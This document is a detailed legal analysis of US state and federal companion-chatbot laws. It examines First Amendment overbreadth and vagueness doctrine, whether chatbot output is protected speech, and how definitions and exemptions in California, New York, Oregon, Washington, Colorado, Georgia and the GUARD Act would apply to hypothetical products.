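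*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case about the Florida and Texas social media laws, set out the steps of the comparison. A court first determines which activities, by which actors, the law regulates. It then decides which applications of the law violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The challenger has to show that the invalid applications substantially outweigh the valid ones.

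For example, a statute might say, "No chatbot may express affection for a user under 18." To determine its scope, a judge would need to know what kinds of chatbot minors use. These would include the five products described earlier, language-practice apps, talking toys, interactive novels and many others.

The judge would then separate the statute's constitutional applications from its unconstitutional ones. The state's strongest case is an AI friend that tells a 14-year-old girl it can't bear to be without her. A game character that swears loyalty to the player is probably protected, because the Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the First Amendment protects video games, including their sale to minors. The state has little reason to restrict a tutor that expresses pride in its pupil or a support agent that consoles a bereaved teenager.

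The final comparison is the least settled part, because the Supreme Court has never specified a unit of measurement. If a judge counted kinds of product, the challenger would probably win, since most products on the list are harmless. If the judge counted messages, the state might do better, because a companion app could send more affectionate messages in a day than all the tutors send in a month.

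### Hunting videos

The statute in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress was targeting "crush videos", in which people torture small animals for the sexual gratification of viewers. But the definition covered any depiction in which someone intentionally maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded or killed a living animal, if the act was illegal where the creation, sale or possession occurred. The government used the statute to convict Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights. The Court compared the size of the market for crush videos and depictions of animal fighting with that of the market for hunting depictions.

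The Court read the definition as written, so it covered wounding or killing an animal even without cruelty. The act shown needed to be illegal only where the depiction was sold or possessed. Hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, so selling a hunting video there could be a crime even if the hunt was lawful where it was filmed. The market for hunting magazines and videos was far larger than the market for crush videos and animal fights. An exception for material of serious value did not save the law, because most hunting videos are simply entertainment. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court would not rely on that promise. Later that year, Congress passed a narrower law limited to crush videos.

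Congress objected to cruelty, but the words "wounded" and "killed" also covered acts that were not cruel. The made-up ban on affection has the same fault. Most affection is welcome, and affection itself does not harm children, so a legislature that used the word would also have to specify what makes the harmful cases harmful.

*Stevens* also limits which applications of a statute a state can count as legitimate. The government had argued that courts could deny protection to a category of speech if its social costs outweighed its value. The Court rejected this test and kept to a short traditional list that includes obscenity, incitement and fraud. *Brown* applied the same principle to speech addressed to children when it struck down California's ban on selling them violent games. A ban on sexual conversations with minors has a firm basis under these cases, because states have long had the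 power to keep sexual material from children. Flattery is not on the list, so a state that bans it has to satisfy the ordinary tests for restrictions on speech.

### "Encourages or induces"

A narrow reading can save a law from overbreadth, as it saved Rockford's noise ordinance from vagueness. Federal law makes it a crime to encourage or induce a noncitizen to enter or live in the United States unlawfully. Helaman Hansen made nearly $2 million by falsely telling hundreds of people that they could become citizens through adult adoption. He argued that the law also covered protected speech. The Ninth Circuit agreed, citing examples such as a lawyer's advice to an undocumented client or information about social services.

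In *United States v. Hansen* (2023) the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It held that Congress had used "encourage" and "induce" in their specialised criminal-law sense, to mean intentionally soliciting or helping with a particular illegal act. On that reading a lawyer who gives honest advice commits no crime. Many of the law's valid applications, such as smuggling people across the border or giving them false papers, involve no speech that the Constitution protects. Hansen had to show that the law's invalid applications were realistic, and he failed because he could not point to anyone the government had prosecuted for protected speech in the roughly 70 years since Congress passed the law's predecessor.

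The saving reading depended on a long history of criminal courts using the two verbs in a technical sense. Courts do not always read "encourage" that way. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a former nurse who urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not merely encouraging or advising one. The ban on encouraging and advising failed strict scrutiny, not an overbreadth challenge, and the victims were adults, but legislators who forbid chatbots to "encourage" self-harm are still using a verb that courts have not read consistently. "Social needs" and "emotional dependence" have no criminal-law history for a judge to draw on.

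Federal judges also have less freedom to narrow state laws than acts of Congress, and may do so only if the statute is "readily susceptible" to the narrower reading. Judge Clay of the Sixth Circuit applied this rule in the Ohio case about parental consent for social media. Ohio's statute tells operators to deny access to a child whose parent does not consent, which looks like a ban on speech. Clay accepted the attorney general's reading that the duties apply only if an operator makes children agree to a contract, so an operator could avoid them by dropping the contract. No court has yet considered narrowing a chatbot law in this way, and a state's lawyers may propose a much milder reading than a company's lawyers do.

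### Losing for want of a record

Since *Moody*, challengers have often lost before a court weighed a law's invalid applications against its valid ones, because they had not shown what the law covered. In the SB 976 case, the Ninth Circuit noted that NetChoice has more than a hundred members but named only six platforms that it thought California's feed restrictions covered, and described how three of them worked. The judges wondered about ESPN, the *Wall Street Journal*, Chess.com and Airbnb. They also needed to know how each feed chose its posts, because a feed that carries out its editors' judgments is probably expressive, while one that only gives users what their clicks suggest they want probably is not. The court assumed that applications nobody had challenged were valid, and NetChoice had not shown any invalid ones to weigh against them. The court admitted that current doctrine might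 make the necessary showing "unrealistic".

NetChoice could not switch to an as-applied challenge to the feed rules. A trade group may sue for its members only if the claim does not require evidence from each of them, and this claim did. A group of chatbot makers would face the same problem, since a court could hardly decide whether a chatbot's replies were expressive without learning how each company had trained and instructed its model.

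The second ruling concerned the Design Code. The trial judge had blocked the whole Code, reasoning that its coverage definition was content-based. The definition lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, including the make-up of its audience and the presence of cartoons. The Ninth Circuit read any one sign as sufficient, so a company could be covered because of its audience figures, whatever it published. California suggested that children might use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, and NetChoice did not directly respond. The court had no evidence about how many children used such services, and it counted that against NetChoice.

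Breadth can therefore help a state defend a law. Each ride-hailing or payment service that the Code covers is probably a valid application, and adds to the total that the challenger's examples must outweigh. A chatbot law that covers support agents and appointment-booking bots as well as companions may draw objections from more companies than a narrow one, but may also be harder to strike down on its face.

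There is an exception for rules that raise the same issue in every application. The court blocked SB 976's rule against showing like counts for everybody, because it could see what the rule did to each covered service without surveying the internet. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court had likewise struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists because the flaw was the same for every charity. Among the new conduct clauses, a law that forbade any chatbot to claim to have feelings would be the best candidate for this exception. The state could answer that a court must look separately at a game's innkeeper character who claims to be sad and a companion app that makes the same claim, because they are not doing the same thing.

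The Ohio case suggests that the problem is not confined to California. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Judge Batchelder voted for the state because NetChoice had not made the showing that *Moody* requires. Judge Clay considered the merits and found no unconstitutional applications. The decision is not yet final. MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice asked the court in July to reconsider the ruling, which the group called "egregiously wrong". MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court said on 17 August that Ohio could not yet enforce the law.

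### Is "social interaction" a topic?

Challengers have tried to avoid the record problem by attacking the coverage definition. They argue that if the definition is content-based, every duty in the law depends on content, so every application faces strict scrutiny and fails. Several district judges have agreed that such definitions are content-based. A judge in Mississippi found that state's law content-based because it covered services for "social interaction" but not services for news, sports, commerce or online games. Judges in Arkansas, Texas and Utah reasoned similarly. A judge in Georgia objected to a different distinction, between content that users post and content that the service itself provides.

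The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in the case of SB 976. The Act mentions social media platforms, which it defines by their social function, but it also covers any other service with a personalised feed. Social media was only its main example, and removing the term would have left the Act's coverage much the same. The judges did not hold that a definition based on social interaction is always neutral. In the Design Code case, other Ninth Circuit judges distinguished the Mississippi ruling and others like it because those statutes specifically targeted social media and the Design Code did not.

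Judges differ because of two Supreme Court cases. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), about a town that set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs, held that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose, even if it names no topic. *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) narrowed this, holding that a classification by function is content-based when it is a proxy for a topic, but not merely because an official has to read the words to apply the law. For example, the Court treats rules about solicitation as content-neutral, even though an official must listen to a person to find out whether they are asking for money.

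Courts could disagree about whether a definition based on companionship regulates speech by its content. SB 243 applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A challenger would say that this separates conversation about loneliness and friendship from conversation about algebra and refunds, and that a regulator could tell the two apart only by judging what the chatbot says. California could reply that companionship is a relationship, whatever the topic of conversation. On this view, an AI friend that talks only about football is still a companion, while a medical assistant that explains loneliness to a researcher is not.

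The state's reply is better as a description of companionship than as a defence of "social needs". SB 976's definition depended on the personalised feed, and the social label was incidental. In SB 243, the reference to social needs is a large part of what separates companions from other humanlike chatbots, so the Mississippi reasoning applies more strongly. A definition based on stored memories and unprompted messages would be closer to SB 976. A law that covers any bot simulating human conversation, as several of the 2026 statutes do, avoids the issue at this stage because it applies to support agents and AI friends alike.

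An exemption can make an otherwise neutral definition content-based. The Ninth Circuit thought it "a close question" whether SB 976 became content-based by exempting sites limited to commercial transactions and consumer reviews, but decided that it did not, because the exemption resembled the rules on solicitation. That reasoning could also help defend SB 243's customer service exemption. SB 243's video game exemption is more open to challenge, because it applies only if the character cannot discuss topics such as mental health, self-harm and sexually explicit conduct. Judge Clay of the Sixth Circuit found Ohio's Act content-based partly because it exempted comments on news sites, and partly because its list of signs that children use a site included subject matter and celebrities. Ohio's definition of an operator also depends on whether users "interact socially", but Clay did not rely on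 that.

A conduct clause about what a chatbot says is harder to defend as neutral. The Ninth Circuit held that SB 976's rule on like counts discriminates by content, and New York's clause on suggestions that a chatbot has emotions singles out a message in the same way. By contrast, the court treated SB 976's requirement that minors' accounts be private by default as neutral, because it applied whatever the minor posted. That requirement had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and it did.

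A statute can survive strict scrutiny. Judge Clay, writing only for himself on this point, thought that Ohio's Act did, because the state had evidence from the Surgeon General and others linking social media to depression and poor body image, and because parental consent addressed the danger of unsupervised use. His reasoning also depended on a contrast with *Brown*, where California had tried to control which games children could buy, while Ohio's Act "says nothing about what subject matter" children may see. New York could make the same argument about evidence if it has comparable studies of chatbots, but it could not easily distinguish *Brown* in the same way, since a ban on flattery controls what the chatbot may tell the child.

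### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

This analysis assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. If it does not, an overbreadth challenge to a ban on flattery would fail because the ban would have no unconstitutional applications. A company would then have to rely mainly on a vagueness challenge, which courts would judge under the more lenient test for business regulation.

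The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech left the question open. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The case settled in January 2026 without an appeals court reviewing the order, which does not bind other judges. Conway did not hold that chatbots have no free speech protection, though the order is often described that way.

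The argument for protecting AI output does not depend on machines having rights. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would give the government power over which answers an AI system may give. A state with that power could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. The Constitution also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any. A teenager who asks a chatbot about contraception or religion has a similar interest in receiving the reply, even though a machine produced it.

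Companies also claim speech rights of their own. In spring 2026, Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok was an expressive act. The argument has some merit, because *Moody* treats a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression, and a developer who trains a model to be blunt or pious, or instructs it to play an innkeeper, has arguably done more to shape the words than a platform does.

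The case against First Amendment protection for chatbot output is that nobody chose the words. A newspaper editor has normally read an article before printing it, but no one at a chatbot company reads a reply before the user does. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argue that rights belong to people, and that people must answer for the machines they build. They observe that companies claim a chatbot's words as their own only when doing so protects them, and otherwise disown them. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI invokes the First Amendment but also describes ChatGPT as offered "as is", with no promise of accuracy. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update. The inconsistency is embarrassing but does not settle the law, because a publisher may disclaim responsibility for a book's accuracy and still have a right to publish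 it.

*Lamont* also offers uncertain support for protecting AI output. The propaganda in that case had human authors, even if they were foreign officials, and the Court had no reason to consider a message that nobody wrote. If a listener's right requires a person who is speaking, the company has to show that its own training and instructions make it the speaker, which would be easier for some products than for others. The game character's lines follow a story that a studio wrote. The support agent's replies about refunds are probably commercial speech, which receives less protection. A general assistant that adapts to whatever its user seems to want resembles the feeds that the Ninth Circuit thought were probably not expressive.

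A trial court ruling on social media adds to the uncertainty. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the judge treated blocking content as protected but recommending it as unprotected. Techdirt, which usually sides with the platforms on free speech, strongly criticised the decision. The distinction would be odd if applied to chatbots, because it might protect a company's refusal to discuss a subject but not the answers it gave. But a recommendation only points to somebody else's words, while a chatbot supplies the words itself, so a judge could accept the San Jose ruling and still protect a chatbot's replies.

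No appeals court appears to have decided the question since *Garcia*. Four months later, in the SB 976 case, the Ninth Circuit called artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark" in a footnote but went no further. More trial courts will have to address the question soon. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a woman's allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In Minnesota, xAI is suing to block a ban on "nudification" tools, which alter pictures to undress people. An article in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* archive calls that law "ridiculously overbroad" while conceding that the tools are bad. Courts may answer the question differently for images than for conversation.

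If courts base protection on listeners' rights, it will matter who may assert those rights. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. In the Ohio case, Judge Clay would not have let NetChoice argue for children, because its members earn money from the use that the state considers harmful, and a well-informed child might prefer the law's protection. Judge Batchelder disagreed with that part of the opinion. The maker of an AI friend has at least as direct an interest in keeping its young users talking, so on Clay's view those users would have to bring any overbreadth claim that depended on their right to hear the AI.

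## Defining companionship

Legislators have defined the scope of companion chatbot legislation in four ways. California and Washington define it by what a system can do. New York and Oregon list things a system does. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, originally covered systems designed for companionship. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska drop the idea of companionship and cover AI systems that hold conversations with the public. These approaches overlap because some drafters combine tests of design and behaviour in one sentence.

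### Capability: "social needs" and "a relationship"

Under the text of California's SB 243 on LegiScan, a companion chatbot is an AI system that has a natural language interface, replies adaptively and in a human-like way, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Any chatbot built on a modern language model meets the first two criteria, so only the phrase about social needs can distinguish companions from other chatbots. The statute does not define social needs, but it mentions two ways of meeting them: showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

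The word "including" comes before those two ways, and courts normally read it as introducing examples. On that reading, the law could cover a chatbot with no memory if it met a user's social needs in some other way. It is also unclear whether a chatbot with both features automatically counts. A friendly tutoring app that remembers its pupils for months seems to have both, but few pupils would say it meets their social needs.

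"Capable" extends the definition to anything a product could do, even if it happens rarely and its maker doesn't want it. The maker of the general assistant may have instructed it to be polite and businesslike, but a user who tells it she is lonely will probably get a kind answer and an offer to talk. However, the statute refers to a system with an interface, not to a model, so the relevant capabilities are those of the product as the operator set it up. A retailer that has blocked its support agent from discussing anything except parcels can argue that the agent is not capable of companionship, even though the underlying model is.

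The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines a companion as a system that gives human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", without mentioning social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) classes this definition with California's as capability-based. Its scope depends largely on the word "relationship", which the bill does not define. A bank has a relationship with its customers, and so does a shop that remembers their sizes. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, it is uncertain under both Washington's law and Oregon's whether a system that keeps information about users and personalises its replies is a companion. The bill's findings might help a judge to narrow the word to exclude services like the bank's, because they describe companions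 as holding "emotionally adaptive conversations" and imitating empathy, affection or intimacy.

### Behaviour: New York's three-part test

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things. It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged, asks unprompted emotion-based questions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt", and sustains a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The word "and" joins the three, so a system that does only two is not an AI companion under this definition.

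Oregon's governor signed a similar law on 31 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) keeps the three-part structure but loosens the part about questions, which need only "suggest or concern emotional topics".

A company can check most of this test by examining its product. It knows whether it stores earlier conversations, and it can see whether the chatbot raises feelings before the user does. Follow-up questions are harder to classify. Suppose a student tells the general assistant that he has failed an exam, and it says it is sorry and asks how he is feeling. He did not invite the question, but it responds to what he wrote. If a court decided that such questions go beyond a direct response, many general assistants would meet the second part of the test. Those that also have memory and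 talkative users would meet the other two parts.

The word "designed" would then be the assistant's main protection, which makes the definition partly intent-based. The word also creates a grammatical problem in Oregon's statute, which covers a system that uses artificial intelligence or emotion-recognising algorithms "that are designed" to simulate a relationship. The plural verb ties the design to the technology instead of the finished system, so a start-up that licensed a general-purpose model for its AI friend could argue that nobody designed that model for relationships. A court would probably reject the argument because it would exempt most of the apps the legislature had in mind, but better drafting would have prevented it.

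An AI system must do all three things to count as a companion, so a company can also avoid the definition by dropping one. Memory would be difficult to give up, since an AI friend that forgot its user every night would lose much of its appeal. Unprompted questions would be easier to drop. An app can send the statement "I was thinking about you today", and its user may well reply at length.

### Intent: the GUARD Act before and after committee

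U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and others introduced the *GUARD Act* on 28 October 2025. It would require companies to verify users' ages and bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. The bill originally defined a companion as a chatbot that gave adaptive, human-like responses and was "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or "interpersonal or emotional interaction".

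Courts know how to apply the word "designed." In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court thought a shopkeeper could tell from an item's features what it was designed for, and a chatbot's instructions, training and advertising offer similar evidence. The rest of the phrase is the problem, because "interpersonal interaction" is close to a description of conversation in general, and a product can "facilitate" a simulated friendship merely by playing along when a user proposes one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the definition would easily cover general-purpose tools like ChatGPT. Basing the definition on intent did little to narrow it, because it named a purpose that nearly all chatbots share.

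The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text, and its chairman reported the new version on 11 May 2026. Duball writes in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the committee approved the bill unanimously. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

The substitute drops the word "designed" and defines a companion by its behaviour. A chatbot now qualifies if it does either of two things while simulating a sustained interpersonal relationship or an emotional interaction. The first is to show "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is to present a persistent persona and hold itself out as a "sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

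Some of these tests are easy to apply, such as whether a chatbot has a persistent persona. But the passage about emotional disclosures depends on what the user does, so a general assistant could count as a companion if a user tells it about a divorce. EFF acknowledged that the revision was narrower but warned that it could still cover a customer service bot that recognises frustration and responds with empathy, as human agents do.

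### Any system that holds a conversation

Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises the enacted definition as an AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. The definition does not depend on memory, emotion or a relationship. Lawyers at DLA Piper and ZwillGen place Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the same group.

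The key word, "primarily", could refer to a product's purpose or to its manner. A coding assistant talks to its user throughout, but people use it to write software. A test of purpose would exclude the coding assistant and perhaps the tutoring app, while a test of manner would cover both, along with the support agent. Much then depends on the list of exclusions.

New York adopted a broader definition in October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to a "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not include the word "primarily" or require human-like responses, so it can cover products that nobody uses as companions. The October law does not replace the 2025 one, so New York will have two definitions in force from 1 January 2027. The new law covers everything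 that meets the older law's three-part test, but without that test's exclusions. A general assistant will probably fall outside the older law but inside the new one, which bans a dozen features for minors.

### The five products under four definitions

The table below applies one law of each kind to the imaginary products. New York's column uses the 2025 definition, and the GUARD Act's column uses the bill as introduced. Colorado's column uses exclusions from the House's version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) and from a Senate committee's amendment to it.

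| Product | California SB 243 (capability) | New York, 2025 law (behaviour) | GUARD Act as introduced (intent) | Colorado HB 26-1263 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Probably covered | Probably not: nobody designed it to simulate a relationship | Probably covered, because it can "facilitate" a simulated friendship | Covered |
| Tutoring app | Unclear: no exclusion for education | Not covered: it asks about algebra, not feelings | Not covered if it cannot leave its subject | Probably not: exclusion for educational tools |
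| Support agent | Not covered while "used only" for customer service | Not covered | Not covered if it cannot leave its subject | Probably not: it is a feature of the retailer's site |
| Game character | Covered unless it cannot talk about anything outside the game | Unclear: no exclusion for games | Covered if it can leave the story | Unclear: a feature of a game, but perhaps one designed for emotional companionship |
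| AI friend | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All four laws cover the AI friend, which is their main task. They differ most on whether they cover the general assistant. New York's 2025 definition excludes it, which suits the assistant's maker but also excludes the product Adam Raine confided in. Legislators who think general assistants cause some of the harm have a reason to prefer the wider definitions.

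Whether New York's definition covers the game character depends on whether the player and the hero count as the same person. The innkeeper remembers the player's choices and might ask, unprompted, whether the hero still grieves for a dead brother. That question is emotional, but it is about the hero's loss. If the player starts talking about a real bereavement and the innkeeper keeps the conversation going, the dialogue concerns "matters personal to the user", and New York has no exclusion for games.

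### When a support agent can also chat

State exemptions for customer service bots are limited by use, but the wording differs. California excludes a bot that is "used only for customer service" or for certain other business tasks, but does not specify whose use counts. A retailer may use a bot only for returns, while a widower uses it on several evenings to talk about his wife. If the customer's use counts, the bot loses its exemption as soon as he does this, and the retailer may not know. New York's 2025 law avoids this problem because it excludes a system "used by a business entity solely for customer service", so only the business's use matters.

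Oregon's bill also relies on purpose. It excludes software that "operates solely for the purpose of customer service or support", whether or not the software can handle natural language. Even so, lawyers at Baker Botts thought, in JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, that the definition of an operator could cover a retailer whose support portal follows up on recent purchases, a university with an AI tutor, and a healthcare system with a chatbot for patients. The enrolled bill excludes customer service, education and some patient care, so these operators could be covered only if their software also does something else. A portal that asks about one purchase and then suggests another might be doing sales as well as support, and "solely" doesn't allow even a minor second purpose.

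Washington's bill exempts a customer service bot on the condition that it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. This could mean that a bot loses the exemption by doing either thing, or only by doing both. The bill's separate exclusion for voice assistants uses "or" where this one uses "and", which suggests that the drafters meant "both" here. Maya's condolences to the bereaved customer are likely to elicit an emotional response, and so is her refusal to refund a late return. If that were enough to lose the exemption, few support agents would be exempt. If Maya must also sustain a relationship to lose it, the retailer needs to know whether remembering the customer's last three parcels counts as one.

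New York's October law has the strictest condition. It exempts a system offered solely for customer service from its prohibition only if the system is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A retailer can instruct Maya to decline other topics and can filter her replies, but these methods make off-topic answers rare, not impossible. It is also unclear what counts as off topic. A sentence of sympathy about a customer's dead husband is not information about a parcel, so a cautious retailer might instruct Maya to ignore his death and ask for the order number.

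### Attachment by design: Georgia

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026), as passed, borrows New York's three-part definition and adds seven exclusions, several of which depend on what a company designed its product to do. A customer service chatbot is exempt if it either does not sustain a relationship across interactions or "is not designed to elicit emotional attachment". Maya would be exempt even if she remembered customers and consoled them, because the retailer did not design her to make them attached. The widower's evening conversations would not change this unless the retailer had encouraged them.

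An enforcer would look for evidence of the design in the operator's written instructions, its measures of success and its advertising. The company controls all of these, so it has better notice of whether the law applies to it than it would under a test based on customers' reactions. "Emotional attachment" is still vague at the margin, since retailers have long tried to make customers fond of their brands. A court would have to distinguish fondness for a shop from attachment to its chatbot, and a cheerful personality with a human name could be evidence of either.

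The exclusion is also partly redundant. Georgia's basic definition already requires that a system be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and a support agent that nobody designed to elicit attachment will seldom meet it. Courts prefer not to treat statutory words as surplus, so a judge might infer from the exclusion that "relationship" has a wider meaning than it seems to. The exclusion does give a retailer a second, simpler defence, which is useful because Georgia allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per knowing violation and counts each user and each day separately. An operator that knowingly broke the law with 10,000 users for a single day could owe up to $100 million.

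### Tutors, games and voice assistants

California's SB 243 has no exclusion for education, so a tutoring company there would have to argue that its app provides "technical assistance" or isn't capable of meeting social needs. Oregon excludes software that operates solely for education. Washington's definition of an operator excludes "those used specifically for educational purposes and educational entities". Read literally, this would let a school offer its pupils an AI friend without becoming an operator, because the exclusion covers educational entities regardless of what their chatbots do.

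Georgia's version is much narrower. It exempts a "narrowly tailored educational tool" designed solely to support specific learning objectives that follow a curriculum, and not to provide open-ended conversational companionship. The algebra app would probably qualify, but it would probably lose the exemption if its maker added a feature to help pupils cope with exam nerves, which supports their learning but appears on few curricula. Colorado's House version instead excluded educational tools not designed to simulate emotional companionship, so a tutoring app there could discuss nerves and stay exempt.

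The conditions on games are harder to meet. California exempts a bot that is part of a video game if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game. A fantasy game about war may well deal with grief and despair, and the studio could lose the exemption if its bot discussed them, even if everything the bot said concerned the plot.

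Oregon's condition has an odder consequence, because its exemption covers software that "does not respond to input on topics such as mental health" and self-harm. If a player tells the innkeeper that he wants to kill himself, and the game stops the story and gives him the number of a crisis line, it has responded to input on self-harm. On a literal reading, it has lost its exemption by doing what the rest of the statute requires companions to do. The studio could show the number in a notice separate from the character's dialogue, and a sensible judge would not penalise the referral anyway. But a company's lawyers may still advise it to have the innkeeper change the subject.

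Georgia offers game studios two exclusions. One covers a character that is "not capable of" open-ended companionship or of discussing self-harm, suicide or sexually explicit conduct. The other covers a system that is limited to replies about the game and "does not discuss" mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors. The exclusions are joined by "or", so a studio needs to satisfy only one. Most will choose the second, because it is easier to record what a character has discussed than to prove what it is incapable of. The second exclusion also covers characters connected with films, television programmes and theme parks.

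A single condition can greatly change what an exemption for voice assistants covers. California and Washington exempt a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". If amusement is an emotional response, a speaker that tells a good joke does not qualify. Oregon's exemption has no conditions, so a company could put an AI friend in a bedside speaker and argue that the law no longer applied. Georgia takes an intermediate approach, exempting a device that is not designed to sustain a relationship or to elicit emotional attachment.

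Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added an exclusion to the definition of a conversational AI service for chatbots inside other products. It covers a feature of another program that is not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction. The feature must also be "not a conversational artificial intelligence service", which is circular because a company would need to know that its feature is outside the definition before it could use the exclusion. The Senate adopted four further amendments on 8 May, three days after the committee acted, and they may have changed the clause. If it survived, a court would presumably ignore the circular part and ask what the feature was designed to do.

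### No constitutional challenge so far

As of early December 2026, thirteen months after New York's first companion chatbot statute took effect, nobody appears to have challenged such a statute on constitutional grounds. NetChoice has been suing over related laws, including New York's on social media warnings. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports separate challenges to New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which regulates addictive feeds, and to a Vermont law.

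The SAFE for Kids suit could affect chatbots indirectly. New York's October law requires operators to determine users' ages with methods permitted under the article of state law that contains the SAFE for Kids Act. If a court blocked that Act, operators might not know which methods remained acceptable, although the October law sets fallback requirements for the period before the relevant rules take effect.

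The federal government is another possible plaintiff. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins. The task force does not seem to have sued over a companion law.

The timing of the laws may explain the lack of legal challenges. The 2025 statutes mostly require notices and protocols for suicidal users, which cost less than a lawsuit. The laws that restrict what a chatbot may write to minors mostly begin on 1 January 2027, so at the start of December a company had only a month left to block New York's October law before then. California also added to its rules in September with a package that includes limits on chatbot sessions, which Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

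Any judgement about these definitions rests on rulings about other laws, chiefly social media laws and older ordinances. The comparison is imperfect, partly because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's own replies are protected speech.

### Which definitions are vague

"Social needs" is the phrase in these coverage definitions most open to a vagueness challenge. It resembles "well-being" in California's Design Code, which the Ninth Circuit found too uncertain when combined with "materially detrimental". There is no agreed list of social needs and no measure of when a chatbot has met one. The singular "a user" raises the same difficulty as the Design Code's "a child", since one very isolated person might find company in a weather app.

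California's best answer is that SB 243's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, which is the same for everybody, whereas the ordinance in *Coates* changed meaning with the feelings of whoever walked past. The state could add that operators can look for human-like features and a sustained relationship. It could also argue that an operator in doubt can easily comply, because an unnecessary notice does a bot little harm. The last argument has force under *Hoffman Estates*, which allows more imprecision when the consequences of a mistake are mild. It is weaker where damages are $1,000 per violation and any injured person may sue.

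A state court could save the phrase by treating the two features as requirements instead of examples. That would bring SB 243 close to Washington's definition, and "able to sustain a relationship" is easier to defend. People disagree about whether a remembered preference makes a relationship, but they disagree about a recognisable fact, as the jurors in *Williams* might. Washington's definition is weakest in its exclusion for customer service, because "likely to elicit emotional responses" specifies neither the emotion nor its strength. On one reading, an operator would have to predict how customers would feel to know whether it was exempt. The legislature's lawyers would say that "likely" refers to an ordinary customer and that the relationship test would decide most cases.

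New York's 2025 definition and Oregon's should survive a vagueness challenge. Like the definition of an addictive feed in SB 976, they describe what a system does with information about its user, and they do not use the word "companion" to define itself. "Emotion-based" and "personal" are imprecise, but a company knows which features to examine. A judge would probably call a dispute over a follow-up question a close case under a clear criterion.

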